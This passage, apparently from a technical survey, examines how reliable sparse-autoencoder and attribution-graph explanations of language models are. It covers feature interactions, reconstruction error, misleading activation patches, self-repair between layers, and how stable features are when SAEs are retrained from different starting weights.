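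Given the word "Beatles" alone, the network rebuilt almost nothing. It did much better on real passages, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". Related words such as the band members' surnames add to the readout for "Beatles", and the negative constant stops them from producing the word when it is absent. "December" similarly helps rebuild "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month does not produce a false "Christmas".

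Someone who tested the "Beatles" feature in this network by switching it on alone would conclude that it does almost nothing. The surrounding features make a difference to the output, so an idealisation that ignores them cannot explain that output. A better explanation would treat the whole group of related words as the cause. The group might act independently of unrelated groups even though its members depend on one another.

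The network did not treat all words like this. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed ReLU to filter out interference. Helpful overlap was more common when the network had fewer dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The penalty increases this overlap because shared directions need shorter arrows. In the example with features 1 and 2, the squared lengths add up to 2, compared with 3 when the arrows are arranged at 120 degrees. Engineers commonly train language models with such a penalty, but rebuilding lists of words is a much simpler task than writing text, so the proportions in a language model could be very different.

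### Dependence that the SAE creates

Sometimes features depend on one another only because of how an SAE has divided up the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies an extreme case. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations contain enormous values, so 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE could represent this direction with one feature, but it often uses several. Each points partly along the direction and partly to the side, and the sideways parts cancel.

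For example, suppose one feature contributes (1, 0.5) and another contributes (1, −0.5), so the activation is (2, 0). If a researcher removes the first feature, the activation becomes (1, −0.5), and its second coordinate is no longer zero.

Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them, which is a common way to choose features for an explanation. For the top 50 in each of four models, they then removed only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features. These features seem to have looked important because removing them broke a cancellation. The effect of removing a feature therefore may not reflect that feature's own contribution.

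### Seven days in a plane

Some properties might need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for this. A multidimensional feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. For instance, if the latitude and longitude of places vary independently, we could treat them as two features. Points around a circle do not split this way, because the position along one axis restricts the position along the other.

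They searched for such features by grouping SAE features with similar directions, and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use the circles, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then located the plane of the circle, moved the activation to the position of a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

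The plane therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the day in the prompt. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not show the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has a clear circle but gets only 8 of the 49 prompts right. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that a Llama model solves problems of this kind by ordinary base-10 addition.

Earlier work had suggested that the circle of days represents time continuously, since "very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They found that the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

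They also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next day. The model's predicted time changed by little more than a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed doubt between two days, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a position between the two days.

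Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This partly restores the case for an explanation with a separate feature for each day, because a sentence normally puts the activation near only one of the seven positions. The model can fit seven features into two dimensions because they rarely need to be on together, which is also why the small layer can fit three.

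But the features are no longer independent when a researcher forces two of them on at once. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle, the arrows for Monday and Wednesday add up to an arrow that points exactly at Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long. Adding the "Wednesday" feature to a sentence about Monday might therefore produce a strong "Tuesday". It is safer to treat the day as one variable with seven possible values and replace one value with another. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers did something similar when they suppressed the "Texas" features while activating the "California" ones.

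Quantities that vary continuously are harder to describe with separate features. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Gurnee and colleagues of a model that keeps count of characters. The model represents the count as a position along a curve, and each dictionary feature covers only a short stretch of it. A list of the active features would show roughly where the activation is on the curve. It would not show the rule by which the model moves along the curve, and that rule explains how the model counts.

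Whether we can ignore interactions thus depends mainly on the features involved. Assuming independence is often good enough for unrelated features at ordinary strengths, but it is unsafe for synonyms, neighbouring values of one quantity, and words that usually occur together. An explanation of a particular answer is also likely to include such related features together.

### What a reconstruction loses

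Even if we knew how all the features in a dictionary interact, we would still have to account for the reconstruction error. The most direct way to measure its importance is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers measure this as an increase in loss, in nats. An increase of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability.

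*ReSAE* (2026) reports replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once with a new type of SAE that used up to 320 features. In the best case, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 nats, so the correct token typically lost about 13% of its probability.

Researchers more often report how much of the variance in the activations a dictionary explains. In 2024, for example, Templeton and colleagues gave a figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. This measure can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but 99.9% of the variance in this model lies along one direction. When they measured only the variance outside that direction, the SAEs had missed 33% of it. An error of that size leaves less than 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, so it barely changes the overall figure.

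Some of this damage came from a fixable fault in the SAEs. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the new SAEs harmed the models' predictions up to 44% less.

The amount of variance an explanation leaves out is also a poor guide to how much the remainder affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into two parts, one containing only about 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger part had this effect in only 5% of trials.

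### An error with a pattern

The evidence suggests that the reconstruction error does not behave like random noise, which later layers might average out. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, replaced activations in a model with 3 billion weights and compared the SAE's errors with random errors of the same size. The SAE's errors changed the model's output probabilities about three times as much.

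In work on Gemma 2 that Shi and colleagues summarise, errors were concentrated in particular places. Their size was largely predictable from the activation itself, and larger dictionaries tended to fail in the same contexts as smaller ones. A curve fitted to the results for Gemma 2 9B implies that a dictionary of 16,000 features misses about 31% of the variance and one of a million misses about 22%. The curve flattens out at about 19%. No one has measured dictionaries large enough to confirm the 19% figure, and a different method might do better, but adding features alone appears to bring diminishing returns.

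Claflin suggests that SAEs miss information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" together with "birthday" implies joy, while "surprise" together with "diagnosis" implies anxiety, and adding up the separate meanings doesn't capture the difference. To test this, Claflin trained an SAE together with two additions, one that made a further contribution for each active feature and one that made a contribution for each pair. With both, the distortion of the output probabilities fell by about 52%.

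This is weaker evidence for interactions than it looks, because most of what the SAE had missed was still additive. The addition that treated features singly reduced the distortion by 51% on its own, while the one for pairs reduced it by only 9%. Claflin did find one unit in the component for combinations whose effects on formal and emotional words did not simply add up. But this unit was the most responsive of 7,500 candidates, and the evidence for the interaction was modest (p = 0.027). Such interactions probably exist, but the experiment does not suggest that they account for most of the error.

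### Error nodes

An explanation that traces causes through several layers has to account for the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues, who introduced sparse feature circuits, included an error node at each point where they used an SAE, to hold whatever the features left out on a given input. They could then remove these nodes to see how well the features worked alone. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes for the activations passed between layers severely damaged the circuit's performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The interpretable features alone were not enough to produce the behaviour the circuit was supposed to explain.

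The diagrams in the Dallas study come from attribution graphs, which use error nodes in a similar way. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues calculated a "replacement score" for these graphs, defined as the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. The score was 0.61 for an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, so the other 39% passed through at least one error node. An older type of transcoder, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.37.

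The difference is due largely to path length. Features accounted for a similar share of the influence at each step, 0.80 with the newer method and 0.78 with the older one, but the average path had 2.3 steps with the newer method and 3.7 with the older one. A path avoids the error nodes only if it avoids them at every step, and 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60, while 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40. Both are close to the measured scores. At 0.80 per step, only about 11% of the influence would avoid the error nodes over ten steps, so an amount of error that is tolerable in a short explanation may be too much for a long one.

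Error nodes also hide causes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes each error node as a starting point in the graph, with nothing leading into it. If the word "Dallas" affects the answer partly through information that the transcoder fails to capture, the graph will show that part of the effect as coming from an error node instead of from "Dallas".

Error nodes make the substitute's output correct by design, so its correctness is no evidence for the explanation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], notes that a graph can be internally consistent and still make wrong predictions about the original model. To check for this, the researchers took the graphs for 86 features from their case studies, removed features one at a time from the original model, and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. They found the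 agreement comparable to that in a similar earlier test on a language model. The 86 features were not a random sample, so we don't know how well the result generalises.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on a model released in 2024. This was their own judgement, which they said was difficult to quantify. The estimate measures something different from the replacement score, since a graph might reveal the main reason for an answer despite having many error nodes, or be too complicated for anyone to understand despite having few.

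### When the remainder changes the answer

An average over many tokens doesn't show whether the remainder matters to a particular answer. If the loss rises by 0.15 nats on average, every prediction may be slightly worse, or nine in ten may be unchanged while the loss on the tenth rises by 1.5 nats, which cuts the correct token's probability to less than a quarter of what it was. We should take the second possibility seriously because SAE errors are concentrated in certain contexts.

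For a single answer, we can instead measure how much of the model's preference comes from the error nodes. Suppose "Austin" scores 4 points more than its nearest rival. If the features contribute 5 points and the error nodes contribute −1, the features are enough to explain why "Austin" won. If the features contribute −1 and the error nodes contribute 5, the features alone would have produced a different answer. An attribution graph shows "Austin" as the output in either case, so anyone who publishes one should also report this division. The figures would cover only the errors' direct effects on the output, but errors in earlier layers can also change the answer by changing which features become active.

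As with independence, researchers have no theory that tells them in advance when they can ignore the remainder. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods should come with a guarantee that the remainder can be ignored, or at least with a test that warns when small details start to matter. They propose to base this on renormalisation, the technique physicists use to work out which details affect a material's large-scale behaviour. Their paper sets out a research programme, and they do not claim that neural networks meet the conditions under which the technique works in physics. Until such a theory exists, researchers have to test each explanation on the original model.

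Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test in the Dallas case by swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones in Haiku itself, where everything the features fail to capture was still present. If the remainder had carried a strong signal for Texas, it should have kept the answer at "Austin", but Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the remainder did not determine which state's capital Haiku named, though a strong enough edit could have overpowered a signal that matters at normal strengths. The test does not rule out an effect on Haiku's confidence. It also does not show that the same features would be enough for another city, since the reconstruction error is different for every prompt.

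## Do interventions on features reveal the mechanism in use?

When researchers replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The experiment shows that changing these features can change the answer, but not that the "Texas" features were the reason Haiku originally said "Austin". An explanation has to describe what the features were doing before the edit, and an edit can work through a route that the network wasn't using. Researchers can also miss a real cause, because removing it may seem to have no effect.

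### A patch that works by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this kind of misleading success occurs. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Only h₃ carries x to the output, because h₂ is always 0 and h₁ has no effect on the output.

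An input of 5 gives hidden values of (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on 5 into the run on 1. The activation extends 5/√2 along v in the run on 5 and 1/√2 in the run on 1, so the patch adds

(4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0).

The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now gives the output it would have given for an input of 5, but h₃ is still 1. The output changed only because the patch changed h₂, which plays no part on any real input. The patch works because v combines h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which is constant across real inputs but can change the output if edited. Measuring along v picks up the variation in h₁, and editing along v transfers that variation to h₂.

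Some common checks would not reveal the problem. The network does produce the patched value, 5/√2, along v. Ablation also makes v look important, because removing the activation's component along v when the input is 5 changes the hidden values to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls to 0. Copying both h₁ and h₂ from the run on 5 into the run on 1 does reveal the problem, since the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

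### The same pattern in GPT-2

To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 detects whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention in later layers uses this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these steps but seemed to contribute little.

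They used distributed alignment search, which learns directions that produce a desired effect when patched, to find a direction for name position among this MLP's neurons. They then removed the inert part of the direction, which cannot affect later layers. An MLP with 3,072 neurons that writes to an activation of 768 numbers has at least 2,304 inert dimensions. For comparison, they repeated the experiment on the activation that layer 8 passes on, where they treated anything that three important attention heads could not read as inert.

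| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the activation after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

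The direction in the MLP behaves like v in the tiny network. Most of its effect disappears when its inert part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly increases the correct name's lead. The direction in the activation passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although a random MLP has learned nothing about names.

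Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with editing facts. Researchers can make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by slightly changing the weights of one MLP, but this doesn't show that the MLP stored the fact. Other researchers had already found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, these edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and that the interventions have almost no effect without the direction's inert part.

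### A reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard Makelov et al.'s results as discoveries about how networks represent information.

One objection from Wu and colleagues is that the test for inert parts rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But if we remove the inert part of the direction (0, 0, 1) and patch along what is left, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues get 1.8 because they use the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its own length. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors to length one, and expect this to make the result worse. But rescaling changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives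 an output of exactly 5.

However, v also gives 5 when we treat it this way. Because the network has only one output, removing everything inert leaves only one direction, and the test cannot distinguish v from h₃. Without the stretching, the test even favours v, which gives 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this example, but it can be more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

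Their deeper objection is that the tiny network has more than one correct description. We can describe its hidden layer using v, a second direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and h₃. In these terms, v contributes x to the output, the second direction contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. The network computes

x − x + x = x.

On this description, v always carries the input, and another direction cancels its effect. Patching v from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 changes only the first term, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

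Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large proportional drop in the correct name's lead can also mean very little. If the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that an effect of this size can matter, because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three such parts could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it probably would not generalise.

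Makelov and colleagues concede that the true explanation of a network is hard to define, that the labels in their tiny example depend on the choice of axes, and that they cannot rule out cancelling signals in any particular MLP. They think such signals are unlikely to be common, because the same argument would imply that they exist in every MLP between two communicating parts of a model, whatever its weights. Wu and colleagues agree that the phenomenon Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, and that a network can have several correct abstractions.

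Even if we accept the description with cancelling signals, v alone does not explain the output. We also have to cite the direction that cancels it, and together they contribute nothing. Similarly, someone who explains GPT-2's answer by the MLP direction needs to say what cancels it, since patching the whole MLP doesn't move the answer towards the other name.

SAEs are less prone to this problem because researchers train them to reconstruct ordinary activations, not to find directions that change the output. In the tiny network, every activation lies along (1, 0, 1), so an SAE would learn that direction instead of v. Moving from 1 to 5 along it gives (5, 0, 5), an activation the network itself produces. The problem can still arise when a researcher searches a large dictionary for the features with the biggest effects, or sets features to values they never take together.

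### Causes with a backup

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making a real cause look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's chosen word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

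For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the chosen word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 3 points would lower the final score by only about 0.9.

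McGrath and colleagues illustrate these responses with a simple model whose output is y = x + f. Here x normally equals an input u, and f is the response of a later part of the model. Suppose u is 3.

- With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x has its normal value, and otherwise f equals u. The output is normally 3 + 0 = 3. If we set x to 0, f becomes 3 and the output is still 3.
- With erasure, f is always −x. The output is normally 3 − 3 = 0. If we set x to 0, the output is still 0.

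Ablation finds no effect in either case. Yet with self-repair, x supplied the whole output, while with erasure, it supplied nothing that lasted.

Philosophers call the self-repair case preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose the mains supply lights a hospital, and a generator starts if the mains fail. The lights would have been on even without the mains, so a simple theory that requires an effect to depend on its cause implies that the mains did not cause them to be on. A common solution is to hold the backup in its actual state. If we keep the generator off, cutting the mains turns out the lights, so the mains are a cause. They are also a direct cause under Woodward's definition, which holds the other variables fixed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help to assign responsibility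 in networks. Roughly, the theory lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we test whether something was a cause.

Measuring a feature's direct effect in a neural network holds any backup fixed, but it holds everything else fixed as well. The "Texas" features are supposed to influence the answer through later features, so freezing all the later layers would hide most of their effect. If researchers freeze nothing, a backup may hide the effect instead. They need to freeze the suspected backup and let the proposed route respond, so they need some idea of the mechanism before they can test it.

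McGrath and colleagues tested whole layers and leave open whether individual features have backups. This possibility matters most for claims that a model doesn't use a feature, because the model may have been using it even if removing it doesn't change the answer. If removing the feature does change the answer, the feature had some effect under that intervention.

### Layers that undo one another

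Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the activation over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to oppose the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the models that showed it, and was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

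The researchers then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, so it was responding to the contribution itself. It almost completely reversed some directions of the contribution and strengthened others by about half, rather than shrinking the whole contribution evenly.

This complicates the use of features from a single layer, because a feature that is clearly active there may be gone one layer later. It may also help explain why steering often needs such strong edits. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction began to weaken once they more than doubled the earlier layer's contribution. They suggest that edits such as holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation work by overwhelming the correction. If so, these edits show what a feature does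 when the network's usual response to it fails. The researchers also propose that layers add several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

### What an error-preserving edit controls for

A researcher who edits an SAE feature also has to handle the reconstruction error e. Suppose "Austin" leads by 4 points, of which the "Texas" feature supplies 2 and e supplies 1.5. If the researcher switches off the feature and replaces the activation with the SAE's new reconstruction, b + Dz′, this also removes e. Assuming that the effects add up, the lead falls by 3.5 points, only 2 of which come from the feature.

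The error-preserving edit, h′ = h + D(z′ − z), leaves e in place, so the lead falls by only 2 points. A null edit, in which z′ equals z, changes nothing under this formula, but using the bare reconstruction would lower the lead by 1.5 points even though no feature had changed.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even when e is kept, the edited activation may not be one the model would naturally produce. If a researcher replaces "Texas" with "California", e still comes from a prompt about Dallas. The misleading patch in the tiny network was the same kind of edit, since it changed the activation only along v and left the rest unchanged.

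They therefore recommend further controls. Researchers can edit another direction by the same amount to see whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. They can also take the replacement value from a real prompt, which avoids extreme strengths, and check whether the edit changes outputs it should leave alone. They argue that even a well-controlled effect supports a causal claim only about the edit, and that explaining the unedited computation takes more evidence.

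### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence according to the claim it is meant to support, because a result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The table below puts their criteria in simpler terms.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's description is right | It fits selected examples | It predicts activity on new examples, both positive and negative | It also survives hard counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
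| The feature predicts an outcome | The two correlate in the training data | It predicts new cases and researchers compare it with a baseline | The prediction generalises, and researchers have checked for confounding and leaked answers |
| The feature plays a role in the mechanism | It is active at the right time, or a poorly controlled edit changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Researchers also change the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error and test other pathways |
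| The feature can control behaviour | A few selected edits succeed | Edits beat a baseline, and researchers check other abilities | Edits beat equally well-tuned alternatives, and researchers test robustness, side effects and persistence |

By this standard, the evidence for the Dallas explanation is at least moderate, because several targeted edits had the predicted effects. Some of the evidence is of the stronger kind, since the "California" features came from a real prompt and the edits left the reconstruction error in place. The intermediate steps also matched the diagram, in that suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital". There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a misleading direction like v.

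There is less evidence about other pathways. The diagram includes a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the published edits do not show how much each path contributes when features are at their normal strengths. A useful further test would swap the state features at the strengths they have on the Oakland prompt while freezing the direct path. If the answer still changed, this would be better evidence that the route through "Texas" is strong enough to determine the answer in ordinary use.

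*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims using Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at one layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. That result does not identify the refusal mechanism or show that the effect will hold for new attacks. The highest rung concerns single cases, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a request that it granted.

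Joshi and colleagues say that claims about single cases are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about networks. If a model is deterministic, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one feature changed and see what the model does. It is harder to decide what the question means. "Without the 'Texas' feature" could mean setting the feature to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, and later layers could be frozen or allowed to respond. These choices can give different answers, so a claim about a single case has to specify what is held fixed, as Joshi and colleagues also say.

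They also distinguish between a component being sufficient for a behaviour and being necessary for it. Patching a component may produce a behaviour that other components could also produce, so it does not show that the component is *the* mechanism. They endorse testing both whether adding a component produces the behaviour and whether removing it stops the behaviour. Running both tests is sensible, but v passes both in the tiny network, and a real cause with a backup can fail the removal test. The two tests therefore need to be combined with patches to the whole component and tests that hold backups fixed.

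In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to claim more than the evidence supported. This result depends on how the study classified words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. But a reader who wants to know whether a feature caused an output still has to check which experiment supports the claim.

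### Control without explanation

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an edit works through the mechanism the network normally uses. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, tests how well researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language by editing its activations. One method, which uses no features, subtracts the average activation for one set of texts from the average for another and adds the difference to the model's activation. Another calculates the difference using SAE features. The first method scored 84.5 and the second 42.3 on a measure that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer.

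According to the survey, the SAE may not account for the whole gap. The researchers selected each method's settings separately, and the two methods had different layers available. The selected settings used the same strength, but the plain method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25. The comparison therefore shows that one complete procedure worked better than the other on this task. To measure the SAE's own contribution, researchers would have to match the other conditions.

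Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show which method better explains why the model normally answers in French. The plain difference may combine vocabulary, grammar, topic and anything else that distinguishes the two sets of texts. Changing all of these at once can help control the model, but it doesn't reveal which of them the model relies on. An edit to a feature that is part of the normal mechanism may also have little effect, because later layers may undo it.

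Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying direct activation differences before training an SAE when the aim is only to control an output. They think SAEs are more useful when researchers want a reusable set of features for discovering things they had not thought to look for. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer in French can reasonably choose the edit with the highest steering score, but that score does not explain why the chatbot switched to French without being asked. Explaining that requires finding what changed in the unedited run.

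## Are the features in the network or made by the method?

The features in the Dallas diagram came from one trained transcoder. If Lindsey and colleagues had trained it again from different starting weights, they might have found different features and drawn a different diagram. A feature-level explanation can describe what caused an answer only if its features are in the network and not just made by the method that found them.

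### A test for real patterns

In the essay *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. One of Dennett's examples is a picture of 900 dots that form black bars, with some dots switched at random between black and white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If 10% of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars briefly and specify the exceptions, which takes about 420 bits. If half the dots are wrong, specifying the exceptions takes as much space as listing the whole picture, so no pattern remains.

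Two people can find different patterns in the same picture. One may use a simple description with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated description with fewer. If both descriptions save space, both patterns are real, and Dennett saw no need for a further fact about which one is true. This view suits pluralists, who doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts.

SAEs appear to pass the test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that replace the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation with the strengths of 64 features, and these kept about 89% of the variance. But passing the test only shows that the activations contain a pattern. A real pattern may not help explain how the network works, because it might come from the text the network is reading, and later layers might not use it.

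### The same data from different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE feature has one direction that determines when it fires and another that it adds to the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner.

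Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest available match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses features that another would include, and a convincing label doesn't mean that a feature would appear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of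 what the model uses.

The threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows two "shared" directions to be up to 46 degrees apart. But the features that recur are not coincidences, because the best match between one direction in 768 dimensions and 16,384 random ones typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. They used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. About 52% of the features in a dictionary were stable, meaning that at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a match. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of the others. With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

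The stable features also mattered more. The unstable ones fired less than half as often and tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. To compensate for the lower firing rate, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. An explanation that cites features with large effects is therefore less likely to depend on the starting weights than the overall percentages suggest. However, these results are averages, and an unstable feature could still matter on a particular prompt.

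### When the plane recurs but the arrows do not

Two dictionaries can contain different features and still describe the same structure. Suppose the activations in some plane point in every direction equally often. An SAE could cover the plane with three arrows 120 degrees apart, because positive amounts of two neighbouring arrows can reach any point between them. Another SAE could use three arrows pointing in the opposite directions. The two SAEs would reconstruct the activations equally well, but each arrow would be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of ½. Under the 0.7 rule, the dictionaries would have no features in common.

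In such a case, an explanation that cites one arrow as a cause depends on the SAE's starting weights, while an explanation that cites the position in the plane does not.

Gerasimov and colleagues think this is how many unstable features arise. They tested the idea on artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a one in four chance of recurring. In GPT-2, unstable features also occupied a similar region in every run, and a classifier trained to recognise them in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

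However, the region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. It had an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the total 768. If we know only that an unstable feature lies somewhere in a space that large, we know little about what the network uses it for. The researchers also say they have identified one way instability can arise, but have not proved that every unstable feature arises this way.

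Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether researchers could identify stable features without training many SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m from three sets of starting weights. About 64% of features were stable when the SAEs used 64 features per token, 56% when they used 128, and 3% when they used 256. Most features at 256 never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable.

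A feature counted as stable in this study if it recurred in both of the other runs, which is a weaker requirement than recurring in 95% of many runs. For example, a feature that recurs in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of passing.

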